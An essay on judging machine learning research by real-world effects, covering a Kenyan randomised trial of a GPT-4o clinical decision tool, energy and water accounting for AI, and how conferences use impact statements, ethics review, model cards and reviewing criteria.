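A benchmark score does not measure a tool's effects on communities or the environment. Suppose a tool spots a real mistake in 30% of clinic visits, clinicians act on half of its warnings, and one correction in fifty prevents a serious illness. The tool then prevents 3 serious illnesses per 1,000 visits. A model that spots mistakes in 33% of visits would prevent 3.3. Persuading clinicians to act on 80% of the original model's warnings would prevent 4.8, without changing any benchmark score.

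### Six challenges from 2012

Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, made the complaint about irises and mushrooms that Raji and colleagues cite. She wanted researchers to report lives, dollars or time saved alongside the usual scores. She reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference and found that, of the 148 with experiments, only one interpreted its results in terms of the field its data came from.

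Her main argument is that although accuracy has the same range for every problem, the same score can mean different things. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want more than 99%, so averaging the two isn't useful. If one method earns a tyre business an extra $10,000 a year and spares 300 patients unnecessary surgery, it is widely useful even though the two results share no metric. A system also doesn't have to outperform humans to be useful, just as a neighbour who runs two miles to fetch a doctor for a sick child doesn't have to run at Olympic speed.

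Wagstaff set the field six challenges, which vary a good deal in how anyone could confirm them:

| Challenge | What makes it easy or hard to confirm |
|---|---|
| A law or legal decision that relies on a machine learning analysis | easy to document, but unjust decisions count too |
| $100 million saved through better decisions | someone must estimate the cost of the decisions people would otherwise have made |
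| A conflict between nations averted by good translation | nobody can observe a war that didn't happen |
| Half as many cybersecurity break-ins, through machine learning defences | the number of attacks also changes for other reasons |
| A life saved by a diagnosis or treatment that a system recommended | doctors can document single cases |
| A 10% rise in a country's Human Development Index | the index combines health, education and income, which depend on almost everything |

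The first has very likely happened, since some American courts consult computer-generated risk scores, though critics of those scores would not call it a success. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a good candidate for the fifth. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. An AI tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Nobody knows whether another clinician would have found the defect in time. A single case can't show whether a tool helps patients in general, but this tool has also been through a randomised trial.

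### From a score to a patient

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

Test results had been very promising. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, physicians compared five models' answers to 507 written cases with those of Kenyan clinicians, without knowing who had written which. The models did better in 9 of 11 areas. On following guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, GPT-4o, which was not one of the five, averaged 4.48 on questions from Rwandan health workers.

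In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool on real patients. They gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days.

| Link in the chain | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score on written questions | 4.48 out of 5 |
| Red warnings that experts judged safe and appropriate, or mostly so | 92% |
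| Clinicians' response to those warnings | 20% followed fully, 57% partly, 23% not at all |
| Odds that experts judged the recorded treatment plan appropriate | 1.7 times as high with the tool |
| Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

The chain held as far as the notes, but it is hard to say whether it broke after that, because the last row is less clear than it looks. The random draw had divided patients unevenly within clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer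 failures to 1 more. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Few readers would guess from this that, before adjustment, treatment had failed for slightly more patients in the AI group.

A clearer answer would need a far larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs roughly

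$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 146,000 patients in all, close to the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public. Only six patients died during the study, so detecting a one-tenth fall in deaths would take nearly 5 million. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. By the time it had seen enough patients, GPT-4o would be a museum piece.

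*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Researchers can easily trace a better treatment plan to the model, but patients care more about outcomes such as survival, which also depend on many other things. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

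### Who gets the credit

An earlier study at Penda shows how much the result depends on the organisation that uses a model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. At first, clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in a comparison group whose warnings the software recorded but didn't display. After Penda sped up the software, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with colleagues, the unresolved share fell to 20%.

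| Reduction in errors, compared with clinicians without the tool | First month (%) | After coaching began (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Treatment | 4.3 | 12.7 |

The model was the same throughout. There is no correct way to divide the credit for the improvement in treatment, such as a third to the model and the rest to Penda, because both were necessary. Coaching people to heed warnings would have had no effect without the warnings.

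The physicians who counted these errors worked from the clinicians' notes. Since the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three in five patients never answered.

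Penda was also an unusually good place to start. A few years earlier, it had introduced simple decision trees that didn't use AI. Together with other improvements, they raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic without that history might gain more from the same model, or might never persuade its staff to look at the warnings.

Average results can also hide harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an earlier version of the tool, whose guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. Reviewers still found harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed at least part of that advice in 59% of those encounters, or nearly one in twenty overall, though the follow-up found no resulting harm.

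Costs were easier to measure than health effects. The model cost 4 cents per patient in the trial, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. At a net saving of 11 cents, Penda would save its patients about $44,000 a year, and meeting Wagstaff's $100 million challenge would take about 900 million visits. Agweyu and colleagues looked for this saving only after the trial, and the figure leaves out the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

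### Frameworks for social impact

Most machine learning systems affect people in more ways than clinical outcomes can measure. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman et al., 2023) defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, "with a focus on active, measurable, harmful impacts". The paper notes that there is no agreed standard for evaluating this impact. Its focus on harm makes sense for a safety review, but a measure of success would also have to count the people a system helps.

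*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) gives examples of what researchers can study beyond the model itself, including jobs, productivity, political polarisation, trust in the media and the water that data centres take from nearby sources. Researchers can put numbers on all of these, but with very different confidence. They can measure water use reliably with a meter, but AI's effect on trust in the media is hard to isolate because trust changes for many reasons at once and there is no country without AI to use as a comparison.

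Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a framework from the social sciences for checking such measurements. It separates the broad idea, its precise definition, the instrument and the resulting numbers. In the Kenyan trial, the idea was benefit to patients, the definition was fewer treatment failures within 14 days, the instrument was follow-up with an expert panel, and the numbers were 102 failures and 94. Someone who thinks 14 days is too short can then object to the definition without disputing the count. Solaiman and colleagues add that no evaluation can justify a use that violates people's rights.

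### Measuring energy

Environmental effects look easier, because electricity has a unit. Researchers usually read the power *P* that a model's chips draw, many times a second, and add up the readings:

$$E \approx \sum_t P(t)\,\Delta t$$

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) took readings every tenth of a second and measured about 1.72 joules per generated token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would use about 516 joules, or 0.14 watt-hours. This counts only the chips, which *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) says use 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, so the total would be between 0.20 and 0.28 watt-hours.

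For a training run, the calculation is simpler:

$$E = \text{chips} \times \text{average power} \times \text{hours} \times \text{overhead}$$

A thousand chips drawing 700 watts each for 30 days would use about 605 megawatt-hours, including an overhead factor of 1.2 for cooling and other equipment.

When Schwartz and colleagues published *Green AI* in 2019, the main worry was training. They proposed that researchers report the computation a result required alongside its accuracy, and described that computation as proportional to the amount needed to process one example, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of training runs needed to tune the system. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that in large deployments, everyday use now takes more energy than training. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, 100 million people sending one prompt a day would use as much energy in 25 days as the hypothetical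 training run.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, 33 times less than a year earlier. Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but OpenAI did not explain how it got the number. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Science News that a rigorous estimate would be a range.

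A median can also mislead. If 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and 10 use a hundred times as much, the median is still 0.24, but the average, which determines total energy use, is 2.6. Such differences between prompts are realistic. Fortune (2025) reported that in tests by the AI Energy Score project, which Luccioni leads, models that reason at length before answering used 30 times as much energy on average as models without that ability or with it switched off. According to Hugging Face, the project runs every model on the same kind of chip and counts only the chip's energy. This makes its comparisons fair but its totals too low.

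Carbon and water figures depend even more on what people count. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per median prompt, which reflects its purchases of clean energy. If the same electricity came from gas generators beside the data centre, at the 640 grams per kilowatt-hour that the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes by default, the figure would be 0.15 grams. Mukherjee (2026) points out in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that Google's figure of five drops of water per prompt leaves out the water that power plants use. According to the United Nations University, the French company Mistral reported 50 millilitres for a page of text, nearly 200 times Google's figure. A page is longer than many answers, but different accounting probably explains most of the gap.

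Outsiders can only estimate a model's energy use when its developer doesn't publish it. The CLEER project measures open models on known hardware, finds the ones whose observed performance is closest to a closed model's, and infers the closed model's energy use from theirs. This is a sensible stopgap, but an unusually efficient or wasteful system would be hard to spot.

### Why efficiency can raise total use

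A more efficient model uses less energy for each task, but the atmosphere responds to the total:

$$\text{total energy} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{energy per task}$$

If energy per task halves and people run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half. Economists call this a rebound, in which a cheaper service attracts more use, and the extra use cancels some of the saving or, as here, more than all of it.

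The International Energy Agency (2026), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If the kinds of task had stayed the same, there would have to be 15 times as many of them. Large providers reported only three times as many users, so much of the rise must have come from training and from heavier use, including video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Ordinary text contributes little, since replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

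These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more capable, and companies invested heavily in them. But hardly anyone would run an agent for hours if each task still used as much energy as it did a few years ago, so efficiency very probably made some of the growth possible. Energy per task is therefore a good way to choose between two models that will do the same work, but it is a poor measure of AI's effect on the climate.

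The total doesn't show who bears the cost either. The agency expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but they are concentrated in particular places. They can raise local electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity. Suppose that each year a data centre gives a million users a benefit worth $5 each and costs 20,000 nearby households an extra $100 each. The benefits come to $5 million and the costs to $2 million, so by simple addition it is a success. Anyone who gives a dollar lost by those households more than two and a half times the weight of a dollar gained by the users will call it a failure. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that the field adopt social welfare as its aim and notes that this will raise many difficulties. Choosing the weight is one of them, and it is a matter for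 the people affected as much as for researchers.

### Research without effects yet

Judging all research by its effects would be a mistake, because some of the most useful work has none for years. In 2002, a committee that counted hours saved or lives improved would have scored the LSTM, the neural network that voice assistants later relied on, close to zero. The Finnish thesis behind backpropagation would have scored no higher in the 1970s. Researchers who had to show effects would choose problems that produce them quickly, or would promise effects they couldn't demonstrate, which is already common in papers.

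Defenders of basic research can reasonably add that understanding is valuable for its own sake. A theorem about how many examples a program needs to learn a task is a success if it is true and interesting, whether or not it has any practical benefit.

Wagstaff criticized work that falls between theory and applications, though she wrote that her argument was not about one versus the other. Her target was the new algorithm with a slightly higher score on a famous dataset, offered as progress on a practical problem that nobody had asked about. Such work doesn't deserve the patience given to basic research unless it explains something, or the credit given to applied research unless somebody uses it. Researchers should be judged by what they claim. Those who say their system will help doctors should eventually show what happened to patients, while those who claim only to have learned something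 about neural networks need only show what they learned.

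## How conferences and reviewers could reward other kinds of success

Machine learning researchers usually have to convince reviewers, rather than patients or householders, that their work succeeded. Reviewers are other researchers, usually three to five per paper, who read it for a conference and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Since 2020 the main conferences have tried several ways of making researchers consider more than performance, and they have left enough records for others to study the results.

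### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that researchers got mixed messages about how the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. NeurIPS warned in its call for papers that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds, but promised on an FAQ page that it would not reject one solely because of its statement.

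*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed for work with no foreseeable application, though 75% of theory papers made some attempt. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement. The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, some of whose authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

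Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and counted the kinds of impact they covered.

| Kind of impact | Share of 300 statements (%) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30 |
| Bias and fairness | 24 |
| Robustness and reliability | 21 |
| Privacy | 19 |
| Generalisability | 15 |
| Accuracy | 13 |
| Environment | 10 |
| Work and employment | 6 |

When NeurIPS asked researchers how their work might affect society, many cited the same merits that Birhane's team had found in the rest of their papers. One team wrote that its method could reach "even higher accuracies", which it called "of high practical relevance". Others listed benefits and ended with a brief caveat, for instance that armies might use any method of this kind.

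The requirement got people to write about harm. Only two of the hundred earlier papers in Birhane's sample mentioned any, whereas about 80% of the 2020 statements contained the word "negative" or a synonym. Counting words is a crude measure, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist question about harms. The current version, which *ARA* (2026) reproduces, asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. According to the instructions printed in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, NeurIPS rejects papers for lacking the checklist, but generally not for answering "no". Researchers therefore have to answer the question, but they don't have to discuss any harms.

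The best evidence on how people fill in such forms comes from EMNLP, a language-processing conference that published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers. In the main part of the conference, 53% of papers dismissed the question about potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao think no paper should, which seems too strict, since a study of verb endings may have no risks worth discussing. More worryingly, of the 2,074 "no" answers that needed a reason, 934 gave one of ten words or fewer, or none at all. Ten words can be enough, but 17% of those who answered "no" on risks left the box empty, compared with 3% on the question about using AI assistants.

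### Ethics review

NeurIPS also began an ethics review in 2020. An ordinary reviewer can flag a paper, and specialists then examine it. In 2021 this led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. ICML has a similar system. Its 2026 review form, printed in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), lets reviewers flag concerns such as discrimination, privacy and legal compliance.

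Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied whether flags change research. They used ICLR, a third major conference, because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers there flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The team found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn and had later appeared elsewhere. In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in another 153 mainly the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing names from the data, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

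Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might easily miss it.

The 17% may understate the effect of flags, because the study leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn, where reviewers had the most influence, and any projects that people abandoned because of a flag. It may also overstate the effect, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. The study doesn't compare flags with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often when they move on. One researcher interviewed for the study had left the methods and results essentially unchanged and compared reviewing to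 a coin flip.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. They also want an ethics review before the full paper, because the team has usually collected its data by the time reviewers see a finished study. An early review would be far more useful for consent, since a team can't easily ask 100,000 people for permission after publishing their photographs. However, conferences would also have to review thousands of plans for papers that are never written.

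### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers who collect data carefully need a place to record how they did it, such as a datasheet. Proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a datasheet describes why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks has adopted the guidelines for datasheets, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024). Trained models have an equivalent, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the original proposal, includes a section on ethics, with questions about sensitive data, uses that affect health or safety, and who might be harmed.

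*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined which sections people had filled in on 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, using data from October 2022.

| Section | All cards (%) | 100 most downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 47 |
| Environmental impact | 2 | 9 |

Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had a section that model-building software appeared to have written automatically, so most developers apparently reported emissions only when it took no effort. A larger and more recent count, cited in *ES-Trace* (2026), found an ethics section in 16.8% of 61,665 cards. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found 21 cards that had ethics headings but only placeholders under them, such as "More information needed".

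Documentation of consent is rarer still. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined 100 popular datasets on four websites. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two came with information about whether those people had consented, and none came with an analysis of how the data might affect them. By contrast, 95 of the 100 came with a description of tasks people had already used the data for. Rondina and colleagues read only the datasets' download pages, so some of the missing information may be in papers.

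On two of the websites, nearly every dataset had links to papers or systems that used it, and on the other two none did, because only the first two had a place for such links. A field for consent would be just as easy to add. Conferences can help too. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 58% of papers in the NeurIPS datasets track discussed social concerns, compared with 12% in journals that publish scientific datasets. Part of the gap could exist because the two kinds of venue may attract different data, but its size suggests that the track's guidelines had some effect.

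Users may reward documentation as well. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each card. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with downloads of similar models.

### Do reviewers still want a record score?

Official review criteria cover more than state-of-the-art performance. A NeurIPS review form quoted in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) defines a "strong accept" as a technically strong paper with novel ideas, high or excellent impact, excellent evaluation, resources and reproducibility, and "no unaddressed ethical considerations". A paper can meet that definition without a record score. But the definition treats ethics only as a reason to lower a paper's rating, as may happen if a team neglects consent. It gives a team no obvious way to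 earn a strong accept by taking exceptional care over consent.

In practice, reviewers may act differently. *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020) describes checking whether a paper beats the state of the art as an easy shortcut for reviewers, and argues that they routinely reject papers simply because they offer new datasets. Oh acknowledges that reviewers still routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, even when a paper is modestly worded. Nobody seems to have counted how often reviewers reject a paper for missing the top score. Nishi's team collected more than 185,000 public reviews from ICLR, so a count is feasible.

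Such a count would have to separate requests for a comparison with the best existing system from demands that a new method beat it. Asking for a comparison is reasonable, because readers need to know how well a new method performs, and a paper can report that its method came second. Requiring the method to come first would rule out a slightly less accurate model trained only on data from people who agreed to its use. Automated reviewers could make either demand more common. *ScholarPeer*, a 2026 system, does well at spotting missing comparisons. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) goes further and instructs language models to consider whether the results show "a significant and clear improvement" over the state of the art.

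*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests a useful test for reviewers, which is to ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A team can look worse for reporting that half the people it asked for consent refused than it would if it had never asked. A reviewer who applied the test would notice this and give the team credit for asking.

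Some venues already use other criteria. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the journal TMLR judges papers on correctness and significance, with no threshold for novelty or benchmark gains. ICML has a track for position papers, which argue for a view, and both Oh and Lotfi's team published their criticisms of benchmark culture there. Separate tracks give researchers somewhere to publish unusual work, but they may also make it easier for reviewers on the main track to keep judging papers as they did before.

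### Changing what papers can claim

Oh's own proposal, which would probably take the least effort, is for reviewers to check that a paper's wording matches its evidence and for conferences to add the question to their checklists. Oh compares this to CONSORT, a checklist that requires medical researchers to disclose how they ran a trial. A researcher who writes "ranks first on this benchmark" is now at a disadvantage against rivals who write "state of the art", so Oh wants conferences to apply the rule to everyone.

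The rule would make claims about accuracy more honest, but it would do more to reward other kinds of success if reviewers also applied it to what Kou calls social claims. A team that says its program will save moderators time would then have to show that it does or remove the claim.

Lotfi and colleagues want to change how conferences choose papers. Reviewers now score several qualities and the conference usually merges them into one ranking. They suggest keeping separate rankings, for example one that mainly rewards novelty and one that rewards benchmark results, and accepting the top papers from each. Suppose a conference has room for two of these papers:

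| Paper | Benchmark results | Novelty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| C | 7 | 6 | **6.5** |
| D | 2 | 10 | 6 |

B and C get in under one merged ranking, but A and D get in under separate rankings. Separate rankings gain the conference a very original paper that would otherwise have been rejected, but lose it B, which was good on both criteria. A conference could add a ranking for safety or consent in the same way, and would have to decide how many places each ranking gets.

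They also suggest a partial lottery, in which chance decides between papers of nearly equal quality. If tired reviewers all use the same shortcut, such as looking for a high score, their mistakes favor the same kinds of papers, and adding more reviewers doesn't help. A lottery removes that bias from the close decisions. It would also reward people for submitting more papers, so a conference that used one would probably need to limit how many each person can submit.

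Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers should judge a paper's idea by whether it predicts something observable. The main example is an invented study of whether language models stay closer to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. If the idea is right, the similarity between prompt and reply should rise as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens, but not in an older kind of network that lacks the relevant mechanism. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers shouldn't reject such a study for using small models or failing to improve a benchmark.

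Researchers could unconsciously adjust a custom-made test until it confirms their favourite idea. Diaz-Rodriguez considers this risk and answers that clear predictions and control experiments would prevent it. They would help, but registering the prediction before running the experiment would help more. The proposal would mainly benefit work that explains how systems behave, including why they fail, and would do little for a team whose achievement is getting consent from everyone in its dataset.

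### Several measures, one ranking

Conferences could also ask for more columns in the results table. HELM, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2022, reports seven kinds of measure for language models: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Readers then have to decide which model is best overall, and there is no neutral way to do that. Even giving every measure equal weight doesn't settle it. Here are three invented models:

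| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consent rate (%) | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 89 | 30 | 59.5 | **56.7** |
| C | 85 | **70** | **77.5** | 50 |

The plain average favours C, because consent rates vary much more than accuracy and so dominate the total. A common remedy is to stretch each measure so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100:

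$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Model B then wins. But if someone enters a weak fourth model, with 45% accuracy and a 10% consent rate, the gaps between the first three models' accuracy scores shrink, and C wins with 94 points to B's 66, even though the weights haven't changed.

One alternative is to keep the measures separate and remove only the models that some other model beats on every measure. This removes few models when there are many measures. If 20 models had unrelated scores on two measures, between three and four would remain on average. With seven measures, the average would be at least 17. Scores on real measures are related, so the list would be shorter, but still too long for someone who has to pick a model.

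Readers who face a long table may look only at the accuracy column, which they already know how to read. The HELM ranking that Oh tested uses only accuracy on MMLU, despite the project's wider aims. A minimum standard avoids some of this problem. For example, a leaderboard could include only models whose developers had permission for at least 60% of their data, and rank those by accuracy. No gain in accuracy could then make up for falling below the minimum. Somebody would still have to choose the percentage, but people can argue about one number in public more easily than about a formula.

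### Paperwork and gaming

Sceptics can cite the impact statements as proof that any new criterion will turn into paperwork. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) warned that researchers would spend their time on the paper itself if the statement had little effect on acceptance, and most statements were short and quickly written. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist makes matters worse by teaching researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

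Rewarding checklist answers can encourage authors to answer "yes" without reading the questions. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions to language conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. This may be because better papers deserve more yeses. But some authors had given the same answer to every question, which suggests that they had not read the questions.

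Accuracy scores have had the same trouble, and the usual response has been to make the tests more secure. Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Is Broken*, for example, propose supervised tests with a changing stock of questions, on the model of university entrance exams. Conferences could protect other measures by checking a random sample of accepted papers and withdrawing those with false answers. Let *p* be an honest paper's chance of acceptance, *g* the extra chance that a false answer brings, and *q* the share of accepted papers that the conference checks. If every check finds the truth, lying doesn't pay when

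$$(p+g)(1-q) < p, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{g}{p+g}$$

If an honest paper has a 25% chance of acceptance and a false answer raises that by 5 percentage points, the conference has to check more than one in six accepted papers to deter false answers. At NeurIPS 2020, that would have meant checking about 317 papers. This is a lot of work, but a heavier penalty, such as a ban from the next conference, would reduce the number of checks needed.

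Checks of this kind work much better for some criteria than others. An inspector can ask for consent forms, rerun a safety test or read an electricity meter, but nobody can verify a prediction about how society might use an algorithm in ten years. A conference that gave points for such predictions would mostly reward good writing. It could still ask for them, since some researchers in the 2020 survey said that thinking about the statement was the most valuable part of writing it.
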